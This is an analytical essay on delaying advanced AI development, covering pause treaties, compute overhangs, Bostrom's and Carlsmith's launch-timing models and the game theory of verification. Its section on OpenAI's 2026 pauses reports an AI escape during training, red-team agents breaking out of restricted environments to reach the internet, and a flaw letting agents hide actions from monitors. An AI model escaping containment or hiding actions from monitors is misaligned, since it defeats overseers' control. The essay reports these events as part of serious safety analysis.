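The halt would last for only part of the decade. Semafor describes a temporary pause in the most advanced research while the industry builds the means to develop AI safely. Countries can begin by modifying data centres to run existing models but not train new ones. This stops progress quickly, and each side can check that the other has stopped. People can keep using the AI they already have, and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports Kokotajlo's view that the economy could still double in size every year.

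Development then resumes slowly, under rules that tie each advance to evidence that it is safe. Alignment work can therefore proceed in stages. Researchers first study the models they have, with those models' help. When outside assessors accept the case for a somewhat stronger model, researchers study that one next and use it as a better assistant. If a company catches a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, it withdraws the model and waits for a remedy. Under Gan's assumptions, researchers learn during the initial stop, while models are still fairly safe, and the later stages allow for the possibility that some lessons come only from stronger models.

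The plan would also make all AI research public. That would help each country verify what the other is doing and let outsiders check safety claims. It would discourage capability research too, because a company couldn't keep a profitable discovery to itself.

A critic commenting on the group's announcement thinks this is backwards, because researchers might publish a method so efficient that people could build superhuman AI on modest hardware, beyond the reach of any rule about data centres. He would restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance and have China and the United States station officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the method and could use it in secret, which would make the agreement hard to sustain.

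Secrecy is better if the main danger is a small group with a clever idea, and openness is better if it is a government or large company that cheats. One participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would favour openness, but gave no source. If the estimate is too high, publication could shorten the delay that the treaty is meant to provide.

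### Does a delay store up a faster advance?

An overhang is computing power or methods that accumulate during a delay and make later progress abrupt. Critics of pauses often argue that stopping development now would only cause a more dangerous leap when it restarted. Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

Under Gan's assumptions, if companies stop at the Automated Coder for a year while their compute quadruples, and then go as fast as they can, the remaining development takes about 11 months instead of 18. The 12-month pause therefore delays completion by only about five months. After a four-year pause, they would have 256 times as much compute and could finish in less than two months. Safety researchers would have had four more years, but almost no time to react to anything that went wrong at the end.

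Methods can also accumulate. The AI Futures Project notes that even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, their staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run models, and they might generate data in advance for later training. Plan A instead holds back improvements in algorithms while its compute keeps growing, so a single algorithmic discovery would have far more hardware to run on. One participant in the discussion therefore thought such a breakthrough would matter more under Plan A than under a plan that limited chips and let algorithms improve.

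In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing, because companies then catch up, passing through the dangerous levels quickly and spending less time operating each model. The same pause after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that taking the same steps twice as fast is no more dangerous in total. Gan acknowledges that catching up faster could add risk if this assumption is wrong. It probably is wrong for companies that rely on learning from one model before training the next.

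The best reply to the objection is that companies don't have to restart at full speed. Under Gan's policy of learning first, the company has four times as much compute after a year but uses only a quarter as large a share of it for capability research. Development then takes the usual 18 months, and the extra compute makes development safer. This works only if the limit on research outlasts the pause. If a law just expires after a year, it creates the overhang that critics fear. Setting a speed for resuming avoids much of that overhang.

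Limiting the supply of chips would stop compute from accumulating. A contributor to Plan A prefers a variant that limits chips and expects it to gain 15–30 years in many circumstances. Algorithms would keep improving, though, so lifting the limit could still cause a jump in AI capabilities.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear doctrine. Each country would be able to destroy the other's stock of chips. If the agreement collapsed, neither would have the accumulated compute for a sprint to superintelligence, so both would have a reason to keep the agreement. The arrangement can't cover chips that inspectors never found, so a country with a large secret stock might gain by breaking the agreement.

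The AI Futures Project considers such a mechanism less important for a slowdown in one country, which it expects to last at most a year or so. The overhang argument applies mainly to long delays, and the longer a treaty is meant to last, the more important it is for its drafters to decide in advance what happens to the chips if it fails.

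## What does waiting cost, and when should it stop?

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from old age and disease. If a safe superintelligence could cure both, help would come too late for roughly 62 million people after a one-year delay, and for more than 600 million after the ten-year postponement in Plan A.

Not all of these deaths count against a delay, because an unsafe superintelligence would save nobody. If a launch has a 50% chance of going well, delaying it by a year loses about 31 million lives on average. But cutting one percentage point from the risk that everyone dies saves about 80 million. By this count, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.4 points.

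Delaying the launch of advanced AI would delay new cures by just as long, even though the cures would take time to reach patients after a successful launch. If they take five years to arrive, launching a year later still means patients get them a year later.

Waiting has other downsides too. People who are ill or poor stay that way for longer. Humanity also remains exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a safe superintelligence might help to prevent. A delay therefore prolongs background risk, which is the yearly chance of death, or of existential catastrophe, from causes other than advanced AI.

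Weaker AI systems could provide some of the benefits during a delay. Carlsmith thinks narrow systems, or ones that don't act on their own, might do many of the things people want from superintelligence. But he expects that relying on them would mean giving up more than enthusiasts hope.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's 2026 paper tries to weigh these costs in detail. He looks for the launch date that would give people now alive the longest lives, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

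His simplest calculation assumes a choice between launching now and never launching. Worldwide life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. He assumes that superintelligence would reduce everyone's yearly chance of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

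If the launch kills everyone with probability P, it lengthens the average life as long as

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any P below about 97%.

Bostrom's 97% limit depends on the assumption that superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If it raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The result also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people valued each year 3% less than the one before, just because it is later, the 1,400 years would be worth about 33 years in today's terms and the 40 years about 18, so the limit would drop from 97% to 44%.

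Bostrom notes that P can also stand for the share of people who die. On that reading, the calculation favours killing 97% of humanity if the other 3% then live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject that, which is a good reason not to treat a longer average life as the only thing that matters. Bostrom doesn't treat it that way, and he says his models do not on their own support any policy.

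### When waiting pays

In practice, people can also launch later, after more safety work. In Bostrom's next model, the launch is therefore a single event that can happen at any time, and the aim is to find the best date. A slightly simpler version gives a rule simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose developers could launch a superintelligence today, with a risk P of killing everyone. Safety research removes a share k (the rate of safety progress) of the remaining risk each year. Meanwhile, people die of other causes at a rate of m a year. Anyone now alive benefits only if they survive until the launch and the launch goes well.

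Waiting a little longer improves the chance that the launch goes well at a rate of k × P a year. It also costs some people their chance to benefit. They die at a rate of m, but they lose something only if the launch would have gone well, so the cost is m × (1 − P). Waiting pays while the gain exceeds the cost, which is as long as

P > m/(k + m).

Once the risk has fallen to that level, it is time to launch. If the risk starts at P, getting there takes

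(1/k) × ln(P × (k + m)/m)

years. With a starting risk of 50% and Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, the results are:

| Rate of safety progress (k) | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 50% | None |
| 5% | 33% | About 8 years |
| 10% | 20% | About 9 years |
| 100% | 2.4% | About 3 years |

If the risk falls at a rate of 100% a year, 37% of the original risk remains after one year, because the rate applies continuously to whatever risk is left.

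The best wait is short when progress is very slow, because people die while the risk hardly changes. At 1% a year, research would lower a 50% risk by half a percentage point in the first year, while 2.5% of people died. The best wait is also short when progress is very fast, because the risk is soon almost gone and more people would die during a longer wait. With these numbers, the best wait is longest, at about nine and a quarter years, when the rate of progress is about 8% a year.

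These waits start on the day a launch becomes possible. If superintelligence is still five years away, research done in those years lowers the risk before the wait starts.

Launching too late does less harm than one might expect. At a rate of 10%, the best wait raises a person's chance of living to see a safe launch from 50% to 64%. A twenty-year wait, more than twice as long as the best one, still gives 57%. Waiting is worse than launching at once only if it lasts more than about 26 years.

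### Bostrom's own figures

Bostrom's formula differs from the simple rule in two ways. His rates of safety progress are the share of risk that has gone after a full year, so his 50% corresponds to a k of about 69%. He also counts the years that people live before the launch, while the simple rule counts only their chance of reaching a safe one. This lowers the level of risk at which he would launch to

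(m − n)/(k + m),

where n is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year. For a starting risk of 50%, the two methods compare as follows:

| Risk removed in a full year | Best wait by the simple rule | Best wait in Bostrom's table |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 9.1 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 11.8 months | 11.9 months |

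The simple rule and Bostrom's formula differ most when progress is slow. At a k of 2.5%, the simple rule gives no wait, while Bostrom's formula gives about 14 months. A reader who reran the calculation also found a misprint in Bostrom's table. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.

### How many people die each year?

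Carlsmith's main numerical disagreement with Bostrom is about the death rate. He divides roughly 60 million yearly deaths by 8 billion people and gets 0.75%, less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%. Carlsmith says he hasn't fully traced the reason for the difference, but he thinks Bostrom's figure is significantly too high.

Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by dividing one by his figure of 40 remaining years of life. This assumes that people are equally likely to die at every age, but most people die old, so fewer of those now alive will die in the next few years than his rate implies. Over ten years, 22% of them would die at a rate of 2.5%, compared with 7% at Carlsmith's 0.75%. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8% a year, so Carlsmith's rate is better for a delay of up to about a decade.

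Correcting the death rate to 0.75% raises the best wait from 9 years to about 20 at 10% progress, and from 8 years to about 27 at 5% progress. These longer waits are somewhat exaggerated, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, someone who accepts Bostrom's view of what matters but corrects this one number should want a considerably longer delay than he recommends.

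### What people want from a longer life

Bostrom also tries several assumptions about how people value their lives. If they discount later years by 3%, the distant centuries that a safe launch might bring are worth less, so they have less reason to hurry. At 50% risk and 10% progress, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. At 1% progress, it rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, waiting means missing more, and the best wait at 1% progress returns to zero.

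Most people are also cautious about their own survival. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them. When Bostrom combines moderate caution with discounting and a doubled quality of life, the best wait at 10% progress is 8.4 years. The adjustments partly cancel out, so the simple model is a fair approximation unless safety progress is very slow.

The best time to launch differs by age. If the risk of launching falls by a tenth each year, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch at 50% risk, because waiting is just as dangerous for them. Someone with a 0.2% chance should prefer to wait until the risk is about 2%. The old, the sick and the poor generally gain more from an early launch, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst-off would wait less. A government would wait longer if it believed that people gain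 little from living much beyond seventy. Bostrom rejects that belief because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In one study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over eighty would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### Medicine without superintelligence

Another reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. That is correct, and his main tables assume no medical breakthrough. But he does consider what would happen if people became confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90% within five years. They would then lose no more by waiting fifty years than they now would by waiting less than ten, and launching in fifty years could make sense.

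Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, though it has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. A funder could reasonably support research on ageing, since a lower death rate would mean fewer people die during a delay, and the research would save lives even if superintelligence never came.

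Other readers suggested cryonics, freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later. Carlsmith points out that even a 50% chance of revival would at most halve the background risk of death, and he thinks the real chance is well below 50%.

### People who don't exist yet

The strongest objections to Bostrom's paper concern the people it leaves out. Human extinction would prevent all future generations from living, while a delay of a few years would barely affect them. In a comment on the paper, Jan Kulveit added that the calculation misses much of what living people want, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He also said he doesn't regard the paper's moral view as the right one overall, only as one that deserves some weight.

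Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's survival on very faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, and that they spend far more on current comforts than on storing nuclear waste safely. The commenter agreed that governments care less about future people, but denied that they are indifferent to extinction. Almost any politician, the commenter said, would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to lead a happy life.

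Most people probably care about future generations to some degree, but less than about their own families. Governments plan decades ahead for the climate, yet a third commenter cited a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest terms.

Even modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. One reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for people now alive is eight months. The sacrifice extends it to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. They give up so little because launching a few years after the best date barely reduces their life expectancy.

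Carlsmith thinks it would be "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future is at risk. He also doubts that Bostrom's model correctly describes what people alive today want. If it did, they would be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they plainly aren't.

### What limits the wait for future generations

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk. If a flourishing civilisation could last a million years, starting it a year late would lose a millionth of its value, while each percentage point of existential risk would lose a hundredth of its value in expectation. Removing one percentage point of risk would therefore justify waiting up to 10,000 years.

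But humanity might not survive a 10,000-year wait. For anyone who cares mainly about the long-term future, the important downside of waiting is the risk of an existential catastrophe from some other cause. Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1% a year, or 10% a century, rounding up from Ord's estimate of about 6% a century.

Carlsmith estimates that a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, even if a safe superintelligence would completely eliminate both background risks. The lower figure applies to people who care mostly about humanity's future, and the higher one to those who care mostly about people alive today. He thinks such a reduction would be quite easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

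His thresholds are, if anything, demanding when the risk is high. If a launch has only an even chance of success, half of the people who die while waiting would have died anyway. The simple rule then requires each year of waiting to cut the risk by less than 0.4 points for the living, and 0.05 points for humanity's future. In the earlier four-problem example, one year cut the risk by 3.5 points, which easily meets both requirements and would still meet them with Bostrom's higher death rate.

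With a background risk of 0.1% a year, a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, the rule gives a wait of about 39 years and a launch at 1% risk. If the background risk were 1% a year, the best wait would fall to about 17 years. Carlsmith worries that as AI spreads, more people will be able to cause a biological catastrophe, which would raise the background risk. But he also expects that the years after a successful launch could still be dangerous, in which case waiting would do less harm than these figures imply.

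Binder's 2021 model, as Bostrom summarises it, compares the background risk that builds up during a wait with the one-off risk of launching. The best time to launch is when safety is improving at the same proportional rate as the background risk is reducing the chance of survival. The simple rule is the same condition with a steady rate of safety progress. It doesn't depend on who is waiting, so it works for a single person, a country or the whole species.

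The economist Charles Jones (2024) models the decision as how long to run AI, rather than as a single launch. In his model, AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year, and a planner chooses the running time that maximises total wellbeing. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Someone who is already comfortable gains little from becoming ten times richer, so they should accept little risk for it. If AI also lowers death rates, the acceptable risk is much higher. Jones's result suggests that Carlsmith and Bostrom are right to concentrate on deaths, because wealth alone would justify much less haste.

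### Would an AI takeover be the end of everything?

The case for a long delay assumes that a catastrophe would destroy almost all the value of the future. An asteroid that killed every living thing clearly would, but an AI takeover might not, because the machines would still be there. They might build a civilisation that lasted millions of years and contained conscious beings with good lives.

A strict utilitarian wants the greatest total wellbeing, whether or not humans are the ones who have it. To conclude that an AI takeover would ruin the future, they need a further premise, such as that the AI systems would not be conscious, would suffer, or would fill the universe with things that have no value. Supporters of delay seldom argue for such a premise in detail. Many of them may simply want humanity to survive, which is reasonable but not strictly utilitarian. Without the further premise,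 a takeover mainly harms the people alive at the time, who are also the people harmed by a delay.

Supporters of delay can reply that there is no particular reason to expect an AI with accidental goals to create anything worthwhile. Critics answer that nobody knows, and that a civilisation created by such an AI could just as well turn out better than a human one.

The disagreement matters less than it seems, unless someone is very optimistic about how good an AI-run civilisation would be. Suppose such a civilisation would be worth a fraction f of a human-guided one. A takeover destroys only 1 − f of the future's value, so the simple rule applies to a risk of (1 − f) × P. In the example with a 39-year wait, an f of 50% reduces the wait to about 32 years, and 90% reduces it to 16. The wait disappears only if f is above roughly 98%. A utilitarian who thinks the AI civilisation is equally likely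 to be worthless or as good as a human one should therefore still favour a long delay. One who expects it to be at least as good on average has no reason to delay for the sake of the future, though they may still want to protect people alive today.

### Deciding when to stop

Some advocates would keep a ban in place until there is a formal proof of safety or almost complete agreement among experts. Carlsmith thinks such standards can mislead people because they ignore the background risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. In the 39-year example, the rule is to launch when the risk from AI falls to 1%. Getting it down to 0.1% would take another 23 years and remove 0.9 percentage points of risk, but humanity would face a background risk of about 2.3% during those years.

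The opposite mistake is to end a delay as soon as progress looks slow. The simple rule can lead to this mistake because it assumes that research removes the same share of the risk each year. In the earlier twenty-year problem, most of the benefit comes near the end. Before ending a delay, officials should consider whether any longer delay would be worthwhile, not just one more year.

Officials will never know the exact risk, so Bostrom also considers what they could learn from tests. In his example, a system's starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its true risk at the time. One pass lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and do more safety work if it keeps failing,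 rather than set a launch date in advance. This works only if the system does not recognise the tests.

How long to wait also depends on who decides. At 10% progress, humanity as a whole should wait until the risk is about 1%. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch at 9% by the same rule. A new safety method that lowered the risk from 20% to 8% could therefore lead that government to launch, even though everyone else would be better off if it waited.

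A delay might also never end. Bostrom compares this danger to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to leave the launch to its successors. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. A treaty could reduce the danger by specifying in advance what evidence would end the delay.

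The table below applies the simple rule to several moral views, with a starting risk of 50%. Each entry gives the best wait, followed by the risk at launch. At 10% progress, most views support a delay of several years and differ mainly on whether to continue it for decades. They differ most when progress is slow. Someone whose view implies a 170-year wait should want any realistic delay to last as long as possible, even though nobody could promise 170 years.

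| What matters | 1% progress a year | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old or ill person's own survival (death rate 10%) | Launch at once (50%) | Launch at once (50%) | 1.7 years (9%) |
| People now alive, with Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Launch at once (50%) | 9 years (20%) | 3 years (2%) |
| The same people, if they would give up a tenth of their chance of seeing a safe launch | 7 years (47%) | 19 years (7%) | 8 years (under 0.1%) |
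| People now alive, with Carlsmith's death rate (0.75%) | 15 years (43%) | 20 years (7%) | 4 years (0.7%) |
| Humanity's whole future | 170 years (9%) | 39 years (1%) | 6 years (0.1%) |
| The whole future, if an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much | Launch at once (50%) | 16 years (10%) | 4 years (1%) |
| The whole future, if an AI civilisation would be worth just as much | Launch at once (50%) | Launch at once (50%) | Launch at once (50%) |

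## How much delay can be had, and how can it backfire?

A company that pauses alone loses first place once the pause outlasts its lead over the next developer. Greenblatt's Plan C puts that lead at two to nine months. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year of delay on its own, while international agreements could gain years and possibly decades. But an agreement can last that long only if each country is confident that the others aren't cheating.

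### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI interrupted its own training twice in 2026. The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward success. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring.

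OpenAI said the pause "did not halt all research". Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when it restarted under new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI had also announced on 7 August that it would slow work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, although Astra had played no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this was the first time a leading developer had made such a commitment over hacking. OpenAI released Astra in September.

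The second pause followed the escape during training in September, which a configuration error had made possible. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed these problems, restricted internet access, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

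These pauses show that a company can stop important training at short notice, find other useful work and start again without obvious damage to its business. They provide little evidence about a delay of several years. OpenAI was repairing particular security faults, so it could tell when most of the work was done, but alignment research has no such clear finishing point. The two pauses also lasted only 25 days in total, much less than a lead of several months. In the four-problem example, a 25-day delay would remove at most a quarter of a percentage point of risk, and these pauses probably removed less because other research continued.

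OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A company under more commercial pressure might be tempted to restart sooner.

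### How long could one country stop?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* similarly describes the best Chinese models as "several months or more" behind. But the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the output of American models and using methods that Americans discovered. They would have less left to copy as they approached the level at which the Americans had stopped.

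Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much difference this makes, assuming that the follower does some research of its own and closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by copying. If the lead is L months and copying accounts for a share s of the follower's progress when the leader stops, the follower catches up in

L × ln(1/(1 − s)) / s

months. With a six-month lead and 80% copying, this comes to 12 months. With 50% copying it is a little over eight months, and with no copying it is just six.

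The formula also implies that the AI Futures Project's estimate of a one-year catch-up time is right only if copying accounts for 58% of Chinese progress when the lead is eight months, or 94% when it is four. Nobody has measured this share, so an official who plans to stop for a year is relying on a guess. Better security would lengthen the catch-up time by leaving the follower less to copy. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of copying extends it from 12 months to nearly 15.

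China could also catch up faster by pooling its chips. According to the AI Futures Project's 2025 *Why America Wins*, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI 5–10%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had barely 1%. China as a whole had about 15%, so a single national project could have nearly matched Google.

A government also has to act early enough. The AI Futures Project said in August that the American government could begin slowing companies with little preparation. A reader of the proposal replied that no existing statute clearly allows this, and estimated that it would take four to six years to pass a new law and write the rules to enforce it. Another pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Both can be right, because Congress usually moves that fast only after a disaster. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a rule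 that takes effect in 2031 will not delay it, so anyone who wants a domestic slowdown should have a bill ready before there is an emergency.

### Better algorithms

Limits on chips become less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can then build the same model with less computing power. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developers stopped and a secret project with a tenth of their compute carried on, it would need algorithms ten times as efficient to match them. At that rate, this would take 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years.

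Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months for each halving. The rate could also change during a pause. AI might double it by doing more of the research, or the loss of researchers and of compute for experiments might cut it in half. The catch-up times vary a great deal:

| Compute needed halves every | Project with a tenth of the compute | Project with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
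| 4 months (AI doubles the central rate) | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 months (fast end of the interval) | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months (slow end of the interval) | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 16 months (the pause halves the central rate) | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |

All these times assume that the secret project gets no more chips. A project that started with a tenth of the compute would catch up in less than a year at the central rate if its compute also doubled every six months. Controlling chips can therefore gain a lot of time even if nobody can control ideas.

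According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A estimates that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to inspectors. A secret project that gathered all the remaining 1% would have a fifteenth of the compute of a developer with Google's 2025 share. At the central rate, it would catch up with that developer's last model in a little over two and a half years. Plan A argues that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That may be true while the open projects are advancing, but Plan A includes a complete pause from 2035 to 2040, which is long enough for such a project to catch up.

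Governments could respond by lowering the limit on compute as algorithms improve. To keep up with the central rate, they would have to halve it every eight months, so after four years it would be a sixty-fourth of the original. By then, inspectors would be looking for much smaller facilities, which are easier to hide.

Banning research on algorithms would be harder still, because governments would have to monitor what people are working on. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed for thorough monitoring frightening in itself. He also notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite signing a treaty against such weapons. He guesses that a large coalition could use controls on compute to stop anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

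### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Gan considers an agreement in which two countries stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. If both comply and the danger ends once one of them reaches the final milestone, a two-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to about 7%. But each country could gain by advancing secretly while the other waits, so the agreement works only if each can detect cheating early enough to resume its own programme before the other overtakes it.

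The time a cheater would need to catch up shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep acquiring chips. A secret programme that starts late in the pause begins with the same models as one that starts early, but has more compute to improve them. In Gan's main example, the follower begins the pause six months behind and compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7.

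Inspectors then have to work harder to find the programme in time, and the cost can exceed what the agreement is worth. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being stopped. A cheat who is caught in time also gets 1.0, because the other country resumes the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught reaches 32%, since

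0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5.

Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, so it will pay at most that much for monitoring. A 32% chance of detecting cheating costs each country about 0.9 if the inspectors have 12 months, but 1.8 if they have only 5.7. The cost equals the gain when the inspectors have 6.9 months left, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, neither country would agree to continue, even though neither has cheated and the gap between their models has not changed.

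That date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |
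| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |

Cheaper monitoring can make some otherwise unworkable agreements possible. If monitoring cost half as much, even countries with equal compute could start such an agreement. Money for inspection technology could therefore do more good if spent before the negotiations than after the pause has begun.

Gan says the main payoffs are not based on evidence and the dates are not forecasts. Gan's most doubtful assumption is that a country could resume its entire research programme in secret. If inspectors can count chips, a country that cheated would have to use far fewer of them and would take longer to catch up, so an agreement could last longer than Gan's dates suggest. Plan A's proposal to let each country destroy the other's chips should also help.

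A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that decides by comparing the payoffs, but more than two thirds of attempts to cheat would go undetected, and few defence ministries would be satisfied with that. Catching nine cheats out of ten would take about six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what each country gains from the agreement.

The leader's threat to resume development also has to be believable. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the model of AI development, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than join one. The follower can then cheat without fear of a response. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable, but rising monitoring costs end the agreement at month 10.4.

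### Would each side rather wait?

Gan assumes that if a country can race without being caught, it does better by racing whatever the other country does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith argues that AI may be more like a stag hunt, in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too, but goes after a hare if they expect the other not to help.

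In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a good reason to rush too, since doing so lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and gives it the power if things go well. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

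Whether that is worth it depends on how much a country values being in charge. Suppose its government rates a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 40, one they share at 70, and extinction at zero. Suppose also that each is equally likely to win if both rush. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives the government these results:

| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
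|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 63 | 16 |
| **It rushes** | 50 | 33 |

The government does best by copying its rival. If it can't tell what the rival will do, it should hold back when it thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. Inspections could therefore help by reassuring each side, even without punishment for cheating. Constant talk of an inevitable race could do the opposite by persuading each government that the other will never stop.

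Gan and Carlsmith both assume a 10% risk if both countries hold back, but they differ on the risk if only one advances. Gan puts that risk at 20%. If it were above 34%, and the other numbers stayed the same, a country would no longer want to cheat, and Gan's example would stop being a prisoner's dilemma. Convincing a government that superintelligence is dangerous even in its own hands could therefore reduce the need for inspections.

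Mutual restraint works only if the people in charge believe that superintelligence is dangerous. A leader who sees little danger in it will rush whatever the rival does, and may not want an agreement at all. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he sees a contest with a prize, and a government that sees it that way has no reason to hold back. Carlsmith claims only that the real incentives might favour restraint, and that nobody should assume otherwise.

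### Concentrated power

An agency that can stop AI development has a lot of power, but within one country it doesn't have to control any AI itself. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building them, and several manufacturers still compete. Carlsmith is therefore fairly relaxed about domestic regulation. He worries much more about international restraint, which is his main concern about how a delay could do harm.

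Suppose the United States wants permission to build a stronger model. An international body would have to examine the model's safety case, which might contain American AI companies' most valuable secrets. If some of the examiners were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, the American government would expect those secrets to leak. One way to avoid this problem is to merge all advanced AI development into a single international project. Another is for one country to become so powerful that it can impose the rules on all the others. Either could leave a few people in control of advanced AI.

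Supporters of delay can reply that a race also concentrates power, because the winner may gain a permanent military advantage. A treaty could divide oversight among several independent bodies and include an expiry date. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. All research would be public, so the examiners would have no secrets to leak. But the leading country would then have to give up much of its lead before it knew whether the agreement would last. Carlsmith expects national security officials to find that very hard to accept.

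### An advantage for authoritarian governments

If only democracies slow down, they might lose their lead in AI, and a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall. Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must stay ahead so that they can shape the rules that govern AI. It says they have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid wasting it. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have often been too reluctant to admit the trade-off between slowing down and staying ahead.

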